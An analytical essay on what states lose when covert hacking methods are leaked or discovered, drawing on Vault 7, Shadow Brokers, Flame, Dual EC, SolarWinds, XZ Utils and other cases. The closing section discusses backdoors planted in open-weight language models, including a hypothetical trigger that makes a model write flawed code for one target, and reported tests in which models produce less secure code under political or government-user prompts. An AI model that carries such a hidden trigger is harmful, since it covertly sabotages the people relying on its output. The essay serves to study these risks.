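The origin of Vault 7 is much clearer, because prosecutors had to prove it in court. Joshua Schulte was a software developer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, the unit that builds its hacking tools. According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, his managers took away his administrator privileges in April 2016 after he abused them, but he had secretly left one session open. On 20 April, after his colleagues went home, he used it to break into the backups and copy the unit's entire tool development archives. He had sent them to WikiLeaks by 5 May.

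WikiLeaks began publishing the Vault 7 files on 7 March 2017 and had made 26 releases by November, the later ones under the name Vault 8. The first release contained more than 7,000 pages and millions of lines of code, according to Courthouse News. It described how the CIA hacked iPhones, Android phones and Samsung televisions.

A CIA task force reported on the theft in October 2017. Senator Ron Wyden obtained part of the report and made it public in 2020. His office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* quotes the task force's description of the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history. According to the Washington Post's article on the report, carried by IOL, Schulte took as much as 34 terabytes, or about 2.2 billion pages. The task force could not establish the exact amount because the unit did not monitor who used its network.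 Staff shared administrator passwords, and the unit had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another, so one person could reach nearly everything.

The task force also found that the unit had neglected to prepare "mitigation packages" in case outsiders learned of its tools, according to The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach*. The damage from exposure therefore depended partly on preparation, because a service that has already decided which operations to stop, which implants to remove and which people to warn will lose less than one that must decide after the news breaks.

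More reassuringly, the task force found that WikiLeaks apparently did not have the "Gold folder", which held the final versions of the tools and their source code. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's later statement that Schulte copied the entire development archives, although the CIA may have stored finished tools separately. If the task force was right, the leak helped outsiders a great deal in recognising CIA tools but less in running them.

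### Damage to the two agencies

The NSA and CIA both had to replace methods they could no longer trust. In November 2017, more than a year after the first Shadow Brokers release, Shane and colleagues reported that much of the NSA's arsenal was "still being replaced" and that the agency was starting fewer new operations because it had to rebuild its tools. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, told them that after such a leak "you essentially have to start over". These press accounts rely on current and former officials, and the NSA's spokesman would not discuss the Shadow Brokers.

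The CIA's deputy director, David Cohen, told the judge who sentenced Schulte that the leak had cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a letter quoted in Fortune (2024). The Justice Department gave the same figure in its announcement, probably from the same estimate. The figure has no breakdown. It could include new tools, abandoned operations, the investigation and repairs to the CIA's own network, but only the first two would be much use to another service in judging the value of a secret method. Cohen was also arguing for a heavy sentence, which gave him a reason to stress the harm, though secrecy would have limited what he could describe.

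The leaks seriously damaged other operations at both agencies, but nobody has publicly estimated the cost. The NSA closed long-running projects, and the CIA shut down some intelligence operations. Cohen wrote that the leak had degraded the CIA's ability to collect intelligence on adversaries and put its personnel and assets directly at risk. People were in danger partly because Schulte's unit wrote software for operations in which a person with access to the target's network helped to install it. If a foreign security service recognises such a tool on a computer in a locked room, it can draw up a short list of people who might have put it there.

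Leaked documents can also expose operations that ended years earlier. Symantec's *Longhorn* describes a hacking group that the security company had tracked since 2014, when it found one of the group's tools inside a Word document. Symantec had samples of four tools and had been blocking them for three years. The group worked Monday to Friday, and one code word in its software was SCOOBYSNACK. Symantec had concluded that the group was well resourced, gathered intelligence and probably came from an English-speaking country in North America.

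Vault 7 provided the missing evidence linking the Longhorn group to the CIA. One file logged changes to a CIA tool called Fluxwire, with the date of each new version. Symantec's samples of a Longhorn tool had acquired the same features on the same dates or a few days apart. The log recorded a change in the software used to build Fluxwire on 25 February 2015, and a sample built that day showed the same change. Longhorn's tools also followed rules in other leaked documents for encryption and for hiding from investigators. Symantec concluded that the group was connected to the documents, which also linked them to the group's 40 targets in at least 16 countries, including governments, banks and energy companies.

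The CIA lost anonymity as well as secrecy in the Vault 7 leak. Any of the 40 victims that had cleaned up an intrusion in 2014 without knowing who was responsible could now be fairly sure it was the CIA. The leak affected the tools' usefulness less than it might seem, because Symantec's customers already had protection against them.

The Shadow Brokers' releases had a similar effect. Soon after the first release, journalists published documents from Edward Snowden's archive confirming that the Equation Group was the NSA, so a report on Equation Group malware was now known to describe American espionage. The Shadow Brokers also identified individuals, including a former NSA hacker whom they named on Twitter. They showed that they knew about classified operations he had carried out, and he cancelled a trip to Singapore for fear that a country he had hacked might have him arrested.

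The leaks damaged trust, and American officials had to explain to close allies and business leaders how NSA tools had come to be used against them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for stockpiling software flaws they could not keep secret, and compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Unlike a stolen missile, which its owner loses and the thief can fire only once, EternalBlue remained in the NSA's hands while everybody else could also use it repeatedly.

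Trust also suffered inside the NSA. Investigators gave employees lie detector tests and suspended some from their jobs. Experienced specialists left for companies that paid better, some of which defended customers against the leaked tools. The agency's spokesman denied that morale had fallen and pointed to more than 140,000 job applications a year. That figure shows the NSA could still attract recruits, but it is little evidence of whether the agency could keep the people who knew how to rebuild its hacking tools.

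Other people's reuse of the leaked tools caused the best-documented harm, nearly all of it to outsiders such as FedEx, which delivered parcels late, and hospitals, which lost days of work. Besides EternalBlue, hackers adapted another leaked tool, EXTRABACON, to work against newer versions of Cisco's software, which suggests that a leaked method can outlast the flaw it was written for. The official statements on Vault 7 describe harm to the CIA and to national security but give no figure for losses to companies or the public.

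None of these accounts shows how far the agencies later recovered. The NSA was still replacing its tools when Shane and colleagues wrote, and Cohen's 2024 letter described what the CIA had lost but not what it had rebuilt. Nairobi Law Monthly, drawing on an Associated Press article, reported that Jesse Furman, the judge in Schulte's case, doubted anyone would learn the full extent of the damage but was sure it was massive.

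### The price of eight stolen exploits

A later theft at a private company comes closer to showing what individual tools are worth. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, which sells exploits to the United States and its closest allies and is a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Between April 2022 and August 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received an 87-month prison sentence in February 2026.

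Court papers list the prices he negotiated. Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that the first tool sold for $240,000, the second for $2 million and the eighth for $500,000. The contracts for all eight promised about $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million. The broker paid part of each price up front and the rest later, and the later payments generally depended on the code continuing to work, according to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. The broker expected some of the flaws to stop being useful and made the seller share that risk.

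The estimates of what the thefts cost Trenchant are much higher and less certain. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* states that Williams admitted causing the company a loss of $35 million. But that figure seems to have begun as his own guess, in an FBI interview, of the value of just two of the tools. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that in May 2026, or soon afterwards, the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he already owed under his plea agreement. The companies submitted their evidence under seal and the court cancelled the hearing on it, so outsiders cannot check how the court reached that amount.

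These amounts measure different things. The broker's price was what one buyer would pay an anonymous seller for stolen goods. Trenchant's loss was presumably the income it could no longer expect from several governments. Neither includes what those governments lost if they had to abandon operations that used the tools. The intelligence agencies described that harm to the court in a sealed statement. Williams's lawyer argued that Trenchant could sell the tools commercially without government permission, and that Williams had picked those least likely to do harm. The judge noted that Williams had nevertheless acknowledged harming the US and Australian intelligence agencies.

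American officials say that Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. A more alarming possibility is that Williams's sale also led to the spread of Coruna, a kit for hacking iPhones. Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that Google first saw the kit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. In July a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and in December it appeared on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, reported that L3Harris had probably designed Coruna's tools. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, noted speculation that they leaked through Williams's sale. The dates are consistent with this, but prosecutors have never identified the products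 that his eight tools attacked, so the link is unproven.

The table sets out the main figures and where each comes from.

| Figure | What it measures | Who bore the loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | Cost of Vault 7 | CIA | Official, without a breakdown |
| Up to 34 terabytes | Data that Schulte took | CIA | Official upper estimate |
| 40 targets in at least 16 countries | Past intrusions that Vault 7 helped to attribute | CIA | Count by Symantec |
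| Over 300,000 computers | WannaCry infections | Third parties | Press figure in SC Magazine |
| $300 million | Attack on a FedEx subsidiary | Third party | The company's own figure, through the press |
| About $4 million | Contract prices for Trenchant's eight tools | None; this is what the broker offered | Court papers |
| $35 million | Trenchant's loss | Contractor | Williams's admission, apparently from his estimate for two tools |
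| $10 million | Compensation for Trenchant and L3Harris | Contractor | Court order |

### Thefts the owner does not notice

Two and a half years after Williams's first sale, in October 2024, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. The CIA did not notice Schulte's theft for almost a year, until WikiLeaks published the files. If a hostile state had taken them and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Weaver suspected that the NSA's files were stolen in 2013, which would mean somebody else had them for three years before the first release. He based this guess on the file dates, which are easy to alter.

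During such a period the owner suffers some of the harm from exposure without knowing it. A rival with the stolen tools can search its own networks for them, watch what the owner collects, feed it false information or use the tools on others, while the owner carries on as if the method were secret. This may be worse than a public leak, after which the owner at least knows which tools to stop using.

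It also means that a thief who publishes stolen tools gives up the chance to exploit them quietly, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's. Schneier guessed in August 2016 that Russia was behind the release and meant it to warn the Obama administration against retaliating for the hacking of the Democratic National Committee. American officials also strongly suspected Russia. If they were right, Russia faced the choice in Axelrod and Iliev's model, but with someone else's methods, and decided that the occasion was important enough to expose them.

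### Losing a toolbox and losing one implant

The leaks are a poor guide to the risk of using a method, because the thieves could have taken the tools just as easily if no one had ever used them. Schulte copied a backup, and Williams downloaded files from a secure network to a portable drive. The Shadow Brokers' files may be an exception. If they came from a server the NSA used for attacks, greater care during operations would have helped protect them, but Gordon and Rosenbach's account makes that source less likely.

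Holding back could even have made the losses worse. EternalBlue had produced intelligence for five years when the NSA lost it, whereas a comparable tool saved for a war would have produced none. The timing model also implies that a service that doubts its own security has less reason to save its best methods. In the example of the ordinary die, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. A one in four chance each year that somebody steals and publishes the method, whether or not the owner has used it, lowers persistence to 0.6 and stealth to 0.3. The owner should then act on a roll of two instead of waiting for a three, because the expected future value lost by using the method falls from 2.08 to 1.31.

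Keeping spares also helps less against theft than against ordinary discovery. Under the RAND figures, a service with three independent flaws had an 86 per cent chance of still having one after five years. A five per cent chance each year that a thief takes all three would cut this to about 67 per cent. Storing the flaws in separate places, with different people in charge, would restore some of the advantage, but the CIA had not done so.

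A large leak is good evidence that a service's methods are valuable as a collection, but dividing the leak's cost by the number of tools gives a misleading price for each one. Suppose a service has five ways into the same telephone, and access to the telephone is worth $50 million. A thief who publishes all five costs the service $50 million, an average of $10 million per method. If a target discovers only one, the service switches to another and may lose little more than the work of replacing the first.

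Someone who finds a single implant also learns much less than someone who reads the owner's archives. For three years, Symantec had working samples from several Longhorn operations, which were enough to block the tools and make a good guess at the region they came from. But it needed the CIA's own development log and internal rules to connect the tools to Vault 7. Someone with one sample from one product would normally have less than Symantec started with, and no manuals, version histories or lists of other tools to compare it with.

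Exposure of a newly planted implant could also do more damage than these leaks in some ways. Many of the leaked tools were years old, and vendors had already patched or learned to detect some of them, whereas a new implant might use the service's latest technique. Trust could suffer more too, because the service would have planted the implant deliberately, while EternalBlue exploited Microsoft's own mistake.

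## What discovered operations gave away

Defenders who catch an operation have to work out the method, and who was behind it, from a few files or some recorded network traffic. Their success varies widely. Two researchers used a single certificate to rebuild most of the unpublished code-breaking attack in the espionage program Flame, but the public still does not know who planted the backdoor that an engineer found in the XZ Utils software in 2024.

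### An unpublished attack inside Flame

In May 2012 Iran's computer emergency team, Kaspersky and the Budapest research group CrySyS Lab announced the discovery of Flame, malware that had been active since at least 2010. Most of the infected computers were in Iran. Flame recorded keystrokes, screens, Skype conversations and microphone audio. It spread within a network by posing as a Windows update, which Windows accepted because it carried a valid Microsoft signature.

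To sign a file, a company runs it through a hash function, which reduces it to a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint. If an attacker can make two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid on the other. Since 2004, researchers had been producing such pairs for MD5, a hash function from 1991. Microsoft was moving away from MD5 but had overlooked a service that issued software licences. Flame's builders got this service to sign a harmless-looking certificate, then copied the signature to a second certificate with the same fingerprint, which let them sign programs as Microsoft.

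Marc Stevens, a cryptographer who had helped develop the published form of this attack, at first assumed that Flame used his work. CWI, the Amsterdam research institute that employed him, announced soon after the discovery that it did not. Only one of the two certificates had turned up, but Stevens had written software that could reconstruct the crucial part of the missing one. The reconstruction revealed an unpublished variant of the attack.

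In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens then reconstructed much of the attack from that one example. They estimated that each forged pair took about 40,000 hours on a single processor core, or three days on 560 cores, which a university group could have managed. One of their reviewers noticed that the builders would not have needed a new variant if they could have found a match by brute force. Outsiders could therefore also use the certificate to put a rough upper limit on the builders' computing power.

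Flame is the clearest public case of an implant exposing an unpublished technique, but it is weak evidence that its owners had been saving the technique for something better. Fillinger and Stevens found "no indications at all of superior techniques". By their best estimate, the attack needed about 27 times as much computation as the best published one, although it might have run faster in practice on suitable hardware. Free tools for the published attack had been available since mid-2009, and the forged certificate was valid from February 2010. Flame's owners could have used those tools if they had worried about revealing what they knew. They probably saw no danger, because no public method then existed for identifying the attack from a certificate.

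Flame's owners lost the signing trick within days. In Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012), the engineer Jonathan Ness described how the company invalidated every certificate authority, past and present, connected with the licensing service and set up a replacement that Windows computers do not trust for signing programs. Microsoft hurried because copycats could have abused the licensing certificates on versions of Windows older than Vista without any code-breaking.

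Discovered operations also gave away who ran them. Researchers found that Flame shared code with Stuxnet. In *U.S., Israel developed Flame computer virus to slow Iranian nuclear efforts*, Nakashima, Miller and Tate then cited unnamed Western officials who said that the United States and Israel had built Flame together to map Iranian networks before sabotaging them. The officials said Flame was discovered after Iran noticed attacks on its oil industry, which Israel had launched alone and without warning the United States. A service can therefore lose a shared method because its partner takes a risk.

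One former American official told Nakashima and colleagues that cyber-collection against Iran's nuclear programme was "way further down the road than this". If so, the service had other ways to collect intelligence, and Flame's discovery hurt it less than the publicity suggested. But a former official would have reason to play down the damage.

Flame's operators tried to erase it in late May 2012 by sending a clean-up program to the computers they still controlled. The program contained a full list of the components and folders to delete, which gave researchers who obtained it an inventory of Flame. In *Flame 2.0*, Guerrero-Saade and Cutler (2019) identified samples from February and March 2014 that somebody had built from Flame's source code, although most people had assumed that Flame ended with the clean-up. They think the operators used the new version until about 2016. The owners had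 lost the certificate trick but kept the rest of their platform. They had also made it harder to study by encrypting its modules with keys that the operators supplied at start-up, so the two researchers could not read most of it. No more than five of 57 antivirus products flagged any of the samples.

### A backdoor that changed hands

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, was one of four methods for generating random numbers that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, recommended in a June 2006 publication. Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. Dual EC starts from a secret number, *s*, and two published points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. It outputs most of the point *sQ* and uses the point *sP* to make its next secret. Whoever chose the points could know a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. Anyone who knew *d* could multiply the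 output by it to get *sP*, and then predict every later number the generator produced.

Without *d*, an attacker would have to solve a problem that much modern cryptography relies on being hard. NSA staff call this kind of access NOBUS, for "nobody but us".

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, described the weakness at a conference in August 2007. They could show that a backdoor was possible, but not that anyone had *d*. NIST continued to recommend Dual EC for another six years. In September 2013 the New York Times drew on Snowden's documents to suggest that the NSA had built in the weakness deliberately. This was evidence of intent, which the 2007 work had lacked, and NIST withdrew its recommendation the same month.

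The companies that had adopted Dual EC suffered much of the damage. The security company RSA had accepted a $10 million contract to include it in a widely used product. Menn (2020) reported in *Spy agency ducks questions about 'back doors' in tech products* that RSA lost credibility and customers, though it said it would not knowingly have installed a backdoor. Other American companies lost business abroad as customers became wary of the NSA's reach. Nobody has separated the effect of Dual EC from that of Snowden's other disclosures, so these losses are evidence that trust matters, but they don't show how much damage the exposure of one backdoor causes.

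The NSA changed its rules afterwards. Three former senior intelligence officials told Menn that before seeking a backdoor, the agency must now weigh the potential fallout and arrange for some kind of warning in case an adversary finds and manipulates it. This is the closest thing in the public record to an official assessment of the harm done when a planted flaw is exposed. The agency would not describe the rules to Senator Wyden's office, and its secret contracts with companies remained outside the review process that the White House strengthened after Snowden's leaks. A former senior NSA official said that many companies were nervous about such work, but that the agencies kept seeking special access because it was too valuable to give up.

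Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), Juniper's engineers knew of the suspicions about Dual EC, but the Pentagon had made it a condition of some future contracts. Juniper thought it had two safeguards. It used its own *Q* instead of NIST's and passed the output through a second generator that would hide the telltale pattern.

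Neither worked. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the firewall software and found that a programming error made it skip the second generator. Juniper has never explained how it chose its *Q*, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had the matching *d*. The 2008 release also lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, a random value that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of each connection. The longer value was enough for someone with *d* to break the encryption.

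In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's systems and replaced its *Q* with their own. They also had to change the answer the software's self-test expected, but almost nothing else. The firewall's output looked as random as before, so no outside test could have revealed the change. Juniper found it in December 2015 while reviewing its own code, more than three years after the first altered release. Checkoway and colleagues bought a firewall, installed a *Q* of their own and decrypted the connections they recorded, showing what the intruders could have done.

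Bloomberg attributed the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to such accusations being made without conclusive evidence. Bloomberg also reported that the group returned in 2014 to add a second backdoor, a master password. That date looks wrong because Checkoway and colleagues found the password in a version from April 2013.

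The intruders lost little when this operation was discovered. The trick had been public since 2007 and Juniper had already built the mechanism for it, so an investigator who found the altered constant learned no new technique. The Americans lost much more. If the NSA did design the weakness, a rival had turned it against equipment the US government used. No other victims have come forward, and Juniper warned customers that they had no way to tell whether anyone had read their traffic.

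Even then the backdoor remained for a time, because Juniper's first repair restored its original *Q*. The company promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings. Juniper Networks (2020) told Congress that it had announced the removal in 2016. In 2018 the NSA told Wyden's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the incident, but later said it could not find the document.

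### Tools copied from an attack

Unlike the intruders at Juniper, who reused a method they could read about, a Chinese group known as Buckeye seems to have reused one it had to work out for itself. The security company Symantec reported in *Buckeye*, published in May 2019, that the group attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 with a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA-linked tool for getting other programs onto a computer. An hour later it attacked a Belgian educational institution. The Shadow Brokers did not publish DoublePulsar until April 2017.

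Unlike the version that later leaked, Buckeye's worked on newer releases of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thought the original developers might have written. The group never used the control program that the NSA's hackers used to manage their tools, which suggests it had obtained only a few of them.

Symantec considered several ways Buckeye could have obtained its version of the NSA tool, but did not claim to know which was right. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that Buckeye recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and built its own version from the traffic. Symantec found less support for the possibilities that somebody stole the tool from a poorly protected server or leaked it from inside. If Buckeye did build its version from recorded traffic, the NSA lost this method by using it, even though the target made no announcement and issued no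 patch.

A loss of this kind is hard for the owner to notice. The tool would have kept working for the NSA, so it would still have had high stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's sense even though a rival was using it too. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News he was surprised that the group had recovered the tools and that it had used them for two years unnoticed.

Symantec saw no sign that Buckeye had used the tools on targets in the United States, although the group had earlier spied mostly on American organisations. The group may have avoided places where the NSA was most likely to recognise its own work, but too few attacks are known to test that guess.

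Buckeye delivered DoublePulsar with a program that exploited two zero-days. One was a flaw that NSA-linked tools also used, which Microsoft patched in March 2017. Buckeye appears to have discovered the other itself, and that flaw stayed secret until Symantec reported it to Microsoft in September 2018. In the attacks Symantec knew of, Buckeye used the program on a handful of targets in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Buckeye may have limited its use to protect the method, or Symantec may have seen only a small share of the attacks.

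People kept using the tools after the group was exposed. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* reported that researchers had linked the group, Buckeye, to China's Ministry of State Security. Buckeye seemed to cease operations in mid-2017, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members that November, but somebody went on using the two tools until at least September 2018. The latest sample dates from 23 March 2019, 11 days after Microsoft patched the second flaw, so its developers apparently still expected to find computers without the update.

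### Keeping most of the victims untouched

The attack on SolarWinds is the best evidence of intruders trying to protect a method while using it. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software large organisations use to monitor their networks. The United States attributed the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders added a backdoor called SUNBURST each time the company's computers assembled a new version of Orion for release, without changing the stored source code. Customers then installed the backdoor as part of a genuine update.

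The attackers who breached SolarWinds prepared slowly. The company reported in *An investigative update of the cyberattack* that they had been in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into Orion. The updates that carried SUNBURST went out between March and June 2020.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded one of these updates, and many press reports gave this as the number of victims, but SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. Internet address records suggested that only a very small proportion of the rest had any contact with the attackers' server.

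Other evidence supports SolarWinds's low figure, though the company had an obvious interest in one. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the attackers had not followed up against every organisation that had the backdoor. Bloomberg's total of nine federal agencies and at least 100 companies included victims the attackers had reached by other means.

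The attackers also tried to make it harder for an investigator who caught them inside one victim's network to trace them back to Orion. Once they had chosen a victim, they switched from the SUNBURST backdoor to a second program, with a custom loader for each victim. Microsoft's researchers found that the attackers had made a special effort to keep the two programs separate. They concluded that the attackers apparently considered the backdoor "too valuable to lose in case of discovery", in a passage quoted by IT World Canada.

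The attackers had good reason to limit the number of victims, because each intrusion risked exposing the backdoor. Suppose that each organisation they entered had a one per cent chance of tracing the intrusion to Orion and telling everyone else. The backdoor would then have about a 37 per cent chance of staying secret through 100 intrusions, and practically none through 18,000. The real probabilities are unknown, but a covert method in a widely used product is more likely to be discovered if its owner attacks more of the product's users.

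Secrecy may not have been the only reason for the small number. Working by hand inside a victim's network takes skilled people, and the SVR may have had only enough of them for 100 intrusions, or may not have been interested in the other customers. Microsoft's evidence that the attackers kept the two programs apart is stronger evidence that they wanted secrecy, because a staff shortage would not explain that extra work.

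The precautions kept the backdoor hidden for about nine months, until the security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. The attackers then lost their access through Orion everywhere, including at thousands of organisations where they had never used it but might have wanted to later. The discovery also revealed how they had tampered with the assembly process. SolarWinds published the details and began building its software in three separate environments, so that an intruder would have to corrupt all three in the same way.

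The SVR could no longer use this route, but it kept trying to reach many targets through suppliers they trusted. In 2021 the same group attacked companies that sell and manage cloud services for others.

### A backdoor caught before anyone could use it

The XZ Utils backdoor is the closest of these cases to the discovery of a dormant implant. XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression programs included in most Linux systems. A person or team using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021, won the trust of its overworked volunteer maintainer and eventually gained the authority to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, parts of which were disguised as test files.

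The XZ Utils backdoor would have given its owner control of many of the servers that installed it. Only someone with a particular secret key could use it, so its builders had achieved the kind of exclusive access that Dual EC was supposed to give. With Dual EC, however, a rival who got into a manufacturer's systems could substitute its own key. To do the same with XZ Utils, a rival would have had to get another altered version past the people who had just removed the first.

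Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident about five weeks after its release. He noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to XZ Utils. He announced his discovery on 29 March, before the stable editions of the major Linux systems had adopted the new version. The backdoor had reached some test and fast-updating editions, but no confirmed victims have emerged.

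The builders lost more than two years of work and, as far as anyone knows, gained nothing. The discovery also revealed their method. Other volunteer projects began to look for helpful strangers who pressed for control. Within weeks the OpenJS Foundation, which supports several widely used programs, reported approaches that resembled the start of the same scheme, though it could not show that the same people were responsible.

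The builders have stayed anonymous. Many experts suspect a state because of the patience and skill involved, but no government has publicly accused one, so the builders have suffered almost no political damage so far. Nobody can say whether they have used the method again, because another false maintainer who behaved well would look like any other volunteer.

### Spending zero-days before a patch

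In early 2021 several groups of hackers exploited four unpatched flaws in Microsoft Exchange, the email software that many organisations run on their own servers. The security company Volexity traced the first known attacks to 3 January. The early attacks were few and selective, but by the end of February the attackers, unlike the SVR, were breaking into servers in large numbers. Microsoft released patches on 2 March and attributed the initial attacks to Hafnium, a group it described as state-sponsored and operating from China.

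The attacks then sped up again, because anyone could now study the patches. ESET, a Slovak security company, counted more than ten groups exploiting the flaws and found that several, including groups associated with China, had started before the patches came out. It detected the attackers' hidden control scripts on over 5,000 servers in more than 115 countries. Estimates of the total number of victims ran to tens of thousands of organisations.

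This may have been less reckless than it looks, because by late February the four flaws were close to losing their value. Orange Tsai, a researcher at the Taiwanese security company DEVCORE, had reported the two most important ones to Microsoft on 5 January, so a patch was on its way. An owner who knew or guessed this had good reason to use the flaws on as many targets as possible while they still worked.

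Axelrod and Iliev's model supports this reasoning. On their uneven die, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, using the method reduces the owner's expected future value by about 7.3. If a coming patch reduces persistence to 0.1 and stealth to zero, the loss falls to just under 1, so even the lowest face, worth 1, justifies an attack. The Exchange attacks are therefore consistent with the model, although they count against the idea that services always conserve their methods.

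It is unclear whether the attackers knew to hurry or, if they did, how they knew. Microsoft gives some security companies advance notice of its patches, and journalists reported that it was investigating whether one of these partners had leaked the information. It has not announced a conclusion. The groups might also have shared the exploits or bought them from a common supplier, which could have led to wider use even if none of them knew about the patch.

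The attackers left control scripts on the servers they entered. Installing Microsoft's patch closed the original way in but did not remove scripts already there, so a method that worked for only days could give access for months. Defenders quickly recognised the scripts, however, and in April the FBI obtained a court's permission to delete them from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first.

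In July 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain and other allies criticised China over the attacks, which Washington and London blamed on hackers connected with the Ministry of State Security. None of these critics imposed sanctions on China for the attacks at the time. If Chinese officials had expected a mild response, the political consequences of exposure would have given them little reason to hold back. China was also about to improve its supply of replacement flaws, because its rule requiring companies to report flaws to the state took effect that September.

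### When owners conserve a method and when they spend it

These methods lasted for very different lengths of time before anyone outside discovered them or said so publicly.

| Case | Time from first known use or release | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Flame | Two years or more | Investigations in Iran and by security researchers |
| Dual EC | 14 months to the first public account of the weakness, seven years to its withdrawal | Mathematical study, then leaked documents |
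| Juniper's altered *Q* | More than three years | The company's review of its own code |
| Buckeye's second zero-day | Two and a half years | Analysis by Symantec |
| SolarWinds | Nine months | A victim's investigation of another theft |
| XZ Utils | Five weeks | An engineer's search for the cause of slow logins |
| Exchange | Two months | Researchers and a security company |

The table probably understates how long these methods last, because it leaves out every method that is still secret. RAND could correct for this in its study of zero-days, but nobody outside the services has the records to do the same for planted backdoors.

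The owners who tried hardest to conserve a method had one that reached many targets, and they expected to keep it for some time. The SVR could choose fewer than 100 victims from up to 18,000 because SUNBURST reported back to it and then waited for instructions. A service can ration a method this way only if it controls who gets attacked. The builders of the XZ Utils backdoor would have had the same control through their secret key, but Freund found the backdoor before it was clear whether they would use it sparingly.

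Owners used their methods freely when they had little to lose from exposure. The groups attacking Exchange were exploiting flaws that Microsoft was about to patch. The intruders at Juniper were using an idea that had been public for five years, and their main risk was losing access to Juniper's customers. Flame's owners fit this pattern less clearly. They seem to have protected the operation more carefully than the technique, since they chose their targets carefully, which helped to keep the program hidden, but used an unpublished attack when a public one would probably have worked.

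None of these owners left a record of its reasons, so their motives are inferred from their behaviour, as in Axelrod and Iliev's own examples. The cases are also a very small and unrepresentative sample. Suppose a service has ten methods, saves six for a war, uses four and gets caught with two. Outsiders will see the two it was caught using and none of the six it saved, and may conclude that it is reckless. They can also make the opposite error, because a service might use a method every day for ten years without anyone noticing.

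The Exchange attacks are enough to disprove a general rule that states conserve zero-days, and SolarWinds is good evidence that they sometimes try to. But discovered cases cannot establish how often services hold back a technique to avoid exposing it.

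## What a discovered implant in model weights would reveal

Someone who finds an implant in an open-weight model has a complete, unchanging copy of it that they can test privately as often as they like. But they lack most of the clues that helped Symantec investigate the CIA's tools. A model's weights are only numbers, so they contain no programmer's code words, no build dates for each version and no address for sending stolen data.

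Suppose an engineer at a defence ministry uses such a model to write software. She notices that the login code it produces has a subtle flaw whenever her prompt mentions the ministry, and only then. She will want to know whether someone planted the flaw deliberately, who the target was, how it was done, whether the model's developer helped, and which other models have the same problem.

### Whether somebody planned it

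Models already behave like this without any known saboteur. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. When CrowdStrike asked for a piece of software, the model wrote secure, working code. When the prompt added that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the program, handled users' data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, a common language for websites.

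Lawfare reported that CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to favour the Communist Party might have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this had affected its code. The invalid PHP fits an accident better than a plot, since a spy would want the target to use the code.

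A larger test had a similarly ambiguous result. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports on more than 2,800 trials of four Chinese models and an American one. When the prompt described the user as working for the US government, the vulnerability score for code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 per cent. The score rose by 20 per cent for MiniMax and five per cent for DeepSeek, did not change for Kimi, and fell by 18 per cent for the American model, Claude. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants Washington to ban the Chinese models from government work, but it concedes that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

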